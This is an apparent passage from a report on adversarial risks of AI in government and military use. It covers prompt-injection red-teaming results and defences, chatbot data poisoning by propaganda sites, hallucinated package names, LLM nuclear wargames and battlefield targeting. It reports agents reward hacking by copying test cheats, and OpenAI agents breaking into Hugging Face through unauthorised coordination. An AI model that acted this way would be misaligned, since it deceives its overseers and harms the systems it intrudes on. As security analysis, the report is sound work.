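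Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate mostly reflects how hard it is to find a working attack. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An adversary can therefore find a working attack in advance and use only that one. Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of new attacks that worked.

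An attacker can develop attacks on one model and use them against another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A foreign intelligence service that doesn't know which model an agency uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one it can rent. One participant wrote a template that presented the situation as a simulation, and variants of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

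Participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action it had to cause. The researchers therefore describe the success rates they measured as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Participants could also switch freely between models, and a few skilled people accounted for many of the successes.

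More capable models weren't reliably safer. The link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection was weak and could have been chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from this that buyers should compare models on security directly.

### One attempt and many

An adversary who can publish one story can usually publish two hundred. Since a model may respond differently each time, the success rate for single attempts can badly understate the danger. The table shows tests that measured success rates for both single and repeated attempts.

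| Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful actions (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Most of 19 models, attacks saved from the 2025 contest | 20% to 60% of scenarios | nearly 100% after 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the success rates in the first and third rows would have reached almost 100%. They didn't, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others. The second row uses attacks that had already worked on at least one model, so it is a harsher test than one with new attacks.

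In February 2026, Anthropic published Opus 4.6 with a system card, a document describing the model's safety. VentureBeat reported from the card that, with safeguards on, attacks on an agent that operated a computer screen had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. No attacks succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment. An agency therefore can't rely on one figure for a model, because the result depends on what the agent is allowed to see and do.

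Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in a June system card that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Citing that card, the firm Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents using Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score, but the attacks may have become stronger between the two models' system cards.

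Claude isn't on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, so these figures are weak evidence about the models that most American service members use. The 2026 contest is more useful because it included earlier versions of all three model families on the portal. When the researchers replayed the saved attacks, Grok 4 and the GPT models were the most resistant after Claude. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google, OpenAI and xAI have had time to change their models since then, and the portal may add its own protections.

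### False stories for chatbots to repeat

An adversary can also mislead a model without giving it instructions, by publishing false stories for it to find. The model then does what its user asked, but uses false information. The same stories can end up in training data, where they amount to data poisoning.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that they might be meant for AI systems instead. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in the rest.

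Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of these citations appeared when a question concerned a narrow claim that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots.

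Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the claim was true, and requests a propagandist might make. The last two kinds are more likely to make a model repeat the claim. The 5% figure is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary user would see. Both studies are more than a year old, though, and chatbots now search the web more.

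Intelligence analysts, however, are more likely than ordinary users to ask about events that reputable outlets don't cover, such as what happened last night in a village of 300 people. An adversary could fill that gap with a handful of articles, which would be cheaper than running 150 websites. Neither study tested this, but the result on narrow claims suggests it could work. Limiting the assistant's tools wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't use them. Analysts would need to see the source of each statement and judge whether that source was trustworthy.

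### Training, marking and filters

Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions more weight than instructions in a document. This explains much of the variation between models, since Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its capability did. GPT-Red, the automated attacker described earlier, also made defending models steadily harder to inject. Users barely notice this defence, but a model trained this way may also ignore document instructions it should follow, such as the steps in a repair manual.

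Training a model to resist injection does not guarantee that it will. Participants in the 2026 contest also broke SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically for this purpose. All the evidence that such training works comes from testing, and it holds only for attacks like those the testers tried.

A simpler method is to mark outside text to help the model recognise it, for example by putting a special character between its words. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that such marking cut the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on the model's work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including this one, with methods designed to get around each. Earlier tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time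 against most of them.

Filters are meant to catch an injection before the model reads it, or a suspicious action before the wrapper runs it. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to be wary of any product claimed to stop prompt injection altogether. In the Opus 4.6 results, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points in a difficult setting. Filters also waste time when they block harmless documents, which could happen often in an agency that studies hostile propaganda.

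David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works, and monitoring may catch them while they do. But given the transfer results, an attacker could avoid detection by practising on a similar public model first, and may then need only a few attempts on the real one.

### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

The remaining defences assume that some injections will succeed and try to limit the damage. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion: a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading email from strangers shouldn't be able to open secret files, since the strangers couldn't open them. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so persuading the model doesn't remove it.

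If an assistant has no tool for sending messages, no wording can make it send one, provided that the surrounding software has no flaws. This protection is much firmer than a low attack success rate. But much of what people want from an agent is for it to read outside material and act on it. Some agencies may respond by not using agents at all. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quotes CAISI as saying that security concerns in US agencies "hinder adoption today".

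Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, tried to preserve more usefulness. Their system, CaMeL, splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For the port example, the program might fetch the stories, extract any mention of fuel from each, and save the results in the analyst's folder. The second model reads the stories and fills in the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and blocks any step that would break a set policy, such as sending text from a secret file to an outside address.

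A passage hidden in a story can't add a step to this program, because the model that wrote it never saw the story. The researchers can therefore prove that certain attacks will fail, however they are worded. The proof assumes that the policies are right and that the software enforcing them has no mistakes. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Someone also has to write the policies, and a system that keeps asking users for approval may teach them to click "yes" without reading.

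The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of what the second model reports. An injected story could still make that model report that the story contains nothing about fuel. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes a way to contain this error, in which the system reads each document separately and allows only a limited kind of answer, such as yes or no. The planted story could then cause a wrong answer about itself but couldn't suppress the other forty. However, the model can no longer compare stories as it reads, so it might miss a delivery that is apparent only from two reports together.

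### Whether the problem can be fixed

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be, because training, marking and detection all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its special privileges on someone else's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". In his view, its owners can only reduce the risk, and shouldn't use a model where they can't tolerate what remains.

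OpenAI largely accepts this, despite its commercial incentive to disagree. In a December 2025 post about its web browser, it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It planned to keep finding attacks before outsiders did, and to train its models against them.

The lack of a built-in separation between data and instructions may not make failures common. A model that only predicts tokens has no built-in grammar either, but it learns grammar well enough that mistakes are rare. It might learn to separate data from instructions equally well, and the low rates for the newest coding agents fit this view. Even rare failures are a risk, however, because attackers search for the documents that cause them, whereas nobody searches for sentences that make a model's grammar fail. The Go program KataGo had also learned its game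 extremely well, and repeated retraining didn't remove its weakness.

CaMeL offers the better reply that a system can be secure against some attacks even if the model inside it isn't. David C would probably agree, since he cites that work and recommends similar designs. He also warns that the danger is building models into everything before such designs are common. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had protected, and a decade of breaches followed before safer defaults became normal.

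For governments, the designs protect actions better than judgements. An agency can set a rule that no text from a foreign website may trigger a message or open a file, and have software enforce it. No rule can ensure that a summary of hostile material is correct, so an analyst who will act on the summary still has to check some of the original documents, including ones it leaves out.

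## Experiments on models that misbehave without an attacker

Language models also fail when nobody has tampered with them or planted text for them to read. They invent facts, give different answers to the same question, and sometimes break the rules in their instructions. These failures harm the owner even without an opponent. They also help an opponent who can exploit them, and there are three main ways to do that.

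An opponent can predict the behaviour and plan around it. If an army's planning assistant nearly always advises waiting after a small border incident, a rival can keep its incidents small. An opponent can also trigger the behaviour through ordinary inputs, such as a public ultimatum that staff officers then describe to the assistant. Unlike a prompt injection, the ultimatum gives the model no instructions. An opponent can also exploit confusion it did not cause, for example by moving troops while a headquarters works out which of its reports are made up.

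The evidence is strongest for prediction. The evidence for prompting comes only from simulations, and none of the experiments below measured what an opponent gains from confusion.

### Invented software packages

Programmers download much of their code as ready-made packages from public registries. When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. Many of these names are open for anyone to register, so an attacker who knows which ones models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one and wait for someone to install it.

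*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examines almost 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. Commercial models have barely improved since 2024, when a study using the same questions found an average of 5.2%. Open-weight models averaged 21.7% in that study, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only one Churilov tested, had a rate of 4.8%.

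These errors are useful to an attacker because they repeat. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which model the victim uses. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. At least one of those packages contained malware, which the registry removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

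So outsiders can predict which package names models will invent, and malicious code has appeared under those names. It's less clear whether anyone chose a name because models invent it. Researchers and defenders register names too, and Churilov didn't try to infer motives or look for victims. An agency could probably block most of these attacks by letting its coding tools install only packages from an approved list.

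### Language models as crisis advisers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still shape the assessments and options that those humans see. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies from 2024 that tested models in this role.

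Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and the models' responses changed with the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what the models decided.

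All of those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, and the other twelve had a deadline. The table leaves out three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

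| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents noticed the pattern. In one game, Claude described GPT-5.2 in its written reasoning as a systematic bluffer that kept doing less than it threatened, and Claude kept escalating against it. This is a fairly direct demonstration of an opponent predicting a model's behaviour and taking advantage of it, although the opponent was another model and the war was simulated.

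GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. On the 19th turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the game turned into all-out war. An enemy who relied on the model's restraint would therefore have done well until the conditions changed, and then lost badly.

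A real adversary can create a deadline by issuing an ultimatum, so this result also bears on prompting through ordinary inputs. But the deadlines in Payne's games were part of the scenario rather than set by either player. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the rest in other ways, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects. It's also unclear why an enemy would want its rival's adviser to become more aggressive. It might hope to make the rival look like the aggressor, but that would be extremely risky.

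After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people in the same position would have acted differently.

Jensen and colleagues tested more models in a simpler way. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, with options ranging from "no escalation" to using nuclear weapons.

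The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. That share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers.

The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, or only about one extra nuclear recommendation in every twelve answers, and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It had no significant effect on the other five models. An adversary might get similar language into a rival's briefings by making threats in public, but nobody has tested this.

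Changing which country the models advised made a bigger difference. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. An enemy can put its opponent's name into the same public model and study the advice. This would help only if the opponent's staff used the model in much the same way, without extra instructions or documents that changed its answers.

Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to these scenarios, noting that even experts can disagree sharply. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show that models are less consistent than a human staff. Only the 2024 study of the US–China crisis directly compares models with experts, and it concerns aggression in models that few people still use.

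### Invented facts

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that has no basis in the model's training data or in the text it was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 13 models hallucinate, using 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages. The models' error rates on the questions they answered ranged from 27% to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate, but it declined to answer 57% of the questions. GPT-4o declined only 4% and was wrong in 45% of its answers.

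The researchers also asked models about things that don't exist, such as plants and medicines whose names they had made by mixing real ones. Mistral 7B treated 95% of these as real, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 405B.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) has since cited these numbers in the debate about military AI, describing them as results for "frontier models". But the tested models date from 2024, and the worst scores came from models with only 7 billion weights, far smaller than that year's frontier models.

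Better figures for current models come from a test of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell each model that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. They then calculate

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In November 2025, the rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. Each answered 39% of the questions correctly.

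A separate net score subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. The best model on that score in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, is right on 79% and, judging by its net score, wrong on about 12%. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

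However, when Fable 5.2 doesn't answer a question correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time, which shows that developers can train a model to decline much more often. A buyer who looked only at the share of correct answers would miss this difference.

Other tests give quite different numbers, so an agency can't learn much from a hallucination rate without knowing which test produced it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test with follow-up questions on law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first posted a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it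 to 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance.

The way a user asks a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models, including older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, on concepts that don't exist. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. An adversary could try to use this by mentioning a fictional regiment in radio traffic, so that an analyst asks an assistant what the regiment does. This is an inference from the test, which had no adversary or military questions.

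Some staff can't check a model's answers because they work on a network without internet access, don't read the language of the source, or have only a few minutes. They have to judge the answers by how they look, and wrong answers can look well researched. In the programming test *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the largest models' made-up answers came with version numbers, quotations from manuals and troubleshooting tables. Kane and Chaudhry worry that in military use, a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets could make operators too trusting.

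If a staff officer put the questions from the Artificial Analysis test to Fable 5.2, roughly one in eight of the answers it gave would be wrong, and the officer couldn't tell which. Checking them all would use up much of the time the model saved. After a few bad experiences, the officer might also dismiss a true warning as another invention, which would help an enemy preparing a surprise attack. That last step is plausible, but these tests measured only the models' answers, not what people did with them.

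### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents that work in teams can pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code just to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

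In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even without example code, 44% of agents working alone cheated when they were told that code would be accepted if it passed the tests.

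Catching cheating didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. But in a smaller team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted into the record.

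The results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an agency shouldn't assume that one supplier's models are always safe. The cheating also didn't always carry over to new work. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

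If dozens of agents maintained an army's supply software, an enemy might try to insert one cheat into their shared record. The planted cheater shows that a single bad example can spread, but Vaid didn't test an outside attacker, and two results suggest that an outsider would find it harder to spread a cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 trials, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number of lone agents that cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

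An enemy would probably want a particular flaw in the finished software, and the experiments don't show that agents would spread one. The enemy might still benefit without planting anything, because software that passed its tests only through cheating may fail when the army needs it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that agents had worked together for days to get cheats accepted and that about 1,200 were involved in unauthorised coordination.

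### Whether an enemy can steer an erratic model

A sceptic could argue that if a model's own users can't predict it, an enemy can't either, and that no general would plan an offensive around advice that changes from day to day. The experiments partly support this. An enemy who had studied DeepSeek's advice still wouldn't know what it had told a headquarters on a given day. In Payne's games, Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and its opponents struggled to predict it.

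I think the sceptic is mostly right about rare decisions. A headquarters may ask for advice on a nuclear crisis only once, so an enemy that shifts the odds by a few points gains very little it can rely on. Routine work gives attackers many more chances. Developers ask models for code every day, so an attacker who has registered an invented package name can wait until a model suggests it to someone. The attacker needs only a tendency that repeats, and the 104 shared names show that such tendencies exist.

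Gemini was hard to predict but still lost eight of its twelve games against the other models. An opponent can benefit from a bad adviser's mistakes without steering it. But when nuclear weapons are involved, an erratic adviser endangers both sides, because it may recommend a strike just when the enemy expects a retreat.

Making a model more consistent would reduce the confusion but could make it easier to predict. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games because it was so consistently restrained. A foreign intelligence service that rents the same commercial model as an agency can look for such habits. The agency can too, with the advantage of knowing its own instructions and documents, but the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

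## Observations from war and government use

Observing a model in a real war avoids the risk that it behaves differently because it is being tested, but finding out what it did is much harder. Militaries classify their failures. An army that fires a missile at a decoy may record that it destroyed a launcher and never learn otherwise. When an army does discover a mistake, it often can't tell whether an enemy caused it. If a model fails to detect a truck, the records look the same whether the cause was enemy netting, dust or poor training data.

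Sometimes there are hardly any records of whether AI helped choose a target. In February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night. Later that month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that algorithms from Project Maven, the older image-recognition programme that now feeds the Maven Smart System, had helped identify the targets. A missile in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and the US military later acknowledged his death. Centcom told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Without a record of whether AI helped choose a target, a command can't tell whether someone fooled the AI.

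Each claim below is therefore labelled "confirmed", "reported" or "alleged". "Confirmed" means that the responsible government has acknowledged it or that physical evidence settles it. "Reported" means that a news organisation describes it, citing unnamed officials or documents. "Alleged" means that only one party's word supports it. Claims about the same case can have different labels. For example, al-Rawi's death is confirmed, but AI's part in it is only reported.

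### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the AI system Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Kane and Chaudhry report roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

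How much of this the AI did is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry write that Centcom used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the first 1,000 targets. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the software provided hundreds of strike coordinates and that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and doesn't recommend targets itself. The Pentagon hasn't published anything that would confirm or refute these reports.

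Many of the targets were probably already known. The US military compiles lists of fixed sites over decades, and software can rank old entries quickly without checking whether they are still correct.

According to Defense One, Maven also draws on open sources, which might include social media posts that hint at where enemy forces are. An opponent can write such posts to mislead the software. Nobody has reported that Iran did this, but it would have needed only some local social media accounts and a rough idea of what Maven collects.

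### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 dead, most of them children, and some other counts are slightly higher. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk, and ProPublica notes that no party to the war other than the United States is known to have any.

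A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The missile went where its operators sent it, so the mistake was in choosing the target. American responsibility is very well supported, but at the time of the mission's finding the Trump administration had neither directly accepted it nor released the Pentagon's findings.

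The leaked findings describe an old record that nobody corrected. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Centcom officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, but the note was in a system that wasn't linked to the targeting database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to two of CNN's sources.

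No inquiry has publicly blamed AI for the strike on the Iranian school. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told The New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Centcom declined to discuss AI's role with The Washington Post (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggests that AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures and an internet search would have found the school.

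Defense One blames AI indirectly, arguing that Maven let staff produce targets faster than they could validate them. The bypassed warnings fit this argument, but commanders have also hurried without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists earlier American strikes on the wrong people, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42. The evidence so far suggests that old data and skipped checks were the direct causes. It is plausible but unproven that Maven's speed made skipped checks more likely.

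Nobody has suggested that Iran caused the error, but adversaries can exploit stale records with little effort. A state that suspects its enemy is working from an old target list can move its commanders out of a listed base, leave the lights on and a few trucks outside, and let the enemy waste missiles on it. Faster targeting would make this tactic more rewarding, since the enemy would strike more of the listed sites before anyone noticed the list was out of date.

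### Accuracy in the field

Few figures exist for how well military models work outside the laboratory.

| System | Conditions | Accuracy | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | General | About 60% (human analysts: 84%) | Reported |
| Project Maven | Bad weather | Below 30% | Reported |
| Experimental US Air Force model | After a change of sensor angle | About 25%, against 90% expected | Confirmed |
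| Ukrainian automatic targeting | Camouflaged targets | Under half | Alleged |
| Israel's Lavender | Officers' spot check | About 90% | Reported; the military disputes it |

The rows aren't comparable, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real targets found or the share of alerts that are right, and the public accounts often don't specify which.

The Maven figures, which Livingstone repeats, come from American officials who spoke to Bloomberg in 2024. The software has probably improved since then, but no newer figures are public. If its performance still drops in bad weather, Maven closely resembles the imaginary detector that misses vehicles in snow. Iranian or Russian planners can read the Bloomberg report. They wouldn't know exactly which conditions reduce the model's performance most, but moving in bad weather takes little extra effort and was already a sensible precaution before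 AI.

The Air Force result is firmer because a general described it on the record. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental target-recognition program had done well under perfect conditions, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program was trained on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. When the data came from a different angle, its success rate collapsed but its confidence didn't, making it "confidently wrong", in the phrase Livingstone quotes.

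The model's high confidence in its wrong answers matters more than its low score. If its confidence were low on unfamiliar views, analysts would know which pictures to check, but high confidence gives them no reason to look. An enemy might also cause this failure without knowing that it exists, because air defences that keep aircraft at a distance force them to view the ground from a shallow angle.

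The best-known figures on Israel come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked about 37,000 people. They said a manual check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

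Lavender's reported errors included marking people who used a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas member, and people such as police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. If the reports are correct, a militant could have confused the system by giving away an old phone, which would have put the person who received it at risk. The investigation didn't show that anyone did this deliberately.

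### Tyres, painted bombers and drones

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Russia hasn't explained why. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, gave the tyres as an example of a way to disrupt image-matching weapons, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. The Defense Post quotes her as saying that, with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models would "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

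Moore was a well-placed official, but she was interpreting another country's behaviour. The War Zone had earlier suggested that the tyres might also break up a bomber's heat signature, and noted that their effectiveness was unknown. It's also unclear whether the weapons involved used machine learning. Some missiles find a target by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture, a method much older than modern neural networks, and tyres could disrupt that comparison just as well.

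Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at its air bases. The War Zone suggests they could be meant to fool the same kind of seeker, but notes that a flat painting lacks some of the features that make a solid decoy convincing. The paintings might briefly fool an analyst looking at satellite images, but their lack of height would be apparent to the sensor on a missile or drone approaching at a low angle.

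Solid decoys have a better record in Ukraine, though they have mostly fooled people rather than AI systems. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine had an interest in making this claim, and the Russians who chose the targets apparently did so by watching drone video, not by using a recognition model.

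Wooden launchers and camouflage have to fool only the software when a drone recognises targets itself. The Ukrainian drone developer in Livingstone's article says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of camouflaged targets. He has commercial reasons to understand this weakness well, and perhaps to promote his own approach to it. His estimate therefore needs independent testing, but it is consistent with the experiments on camouflage.

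### When people stop checking

People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its output without enough scrutiny. This automation bias makes human review less likely to catch an AI system's errors. Reviewers may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the second kind in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no aid.

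The participants were students, and trained officers may do better. But hiding attacks depend on this kind of error. A crew that gets its truck past the detector is more likely to stay hidden if the analyst has stopped looking for trucks the detector didn't flag. So a fallible detector could leave an army worse at finding hidden vehicles than its analysts were before, at least when the enemy has prepared those vehicles to evade the detector.

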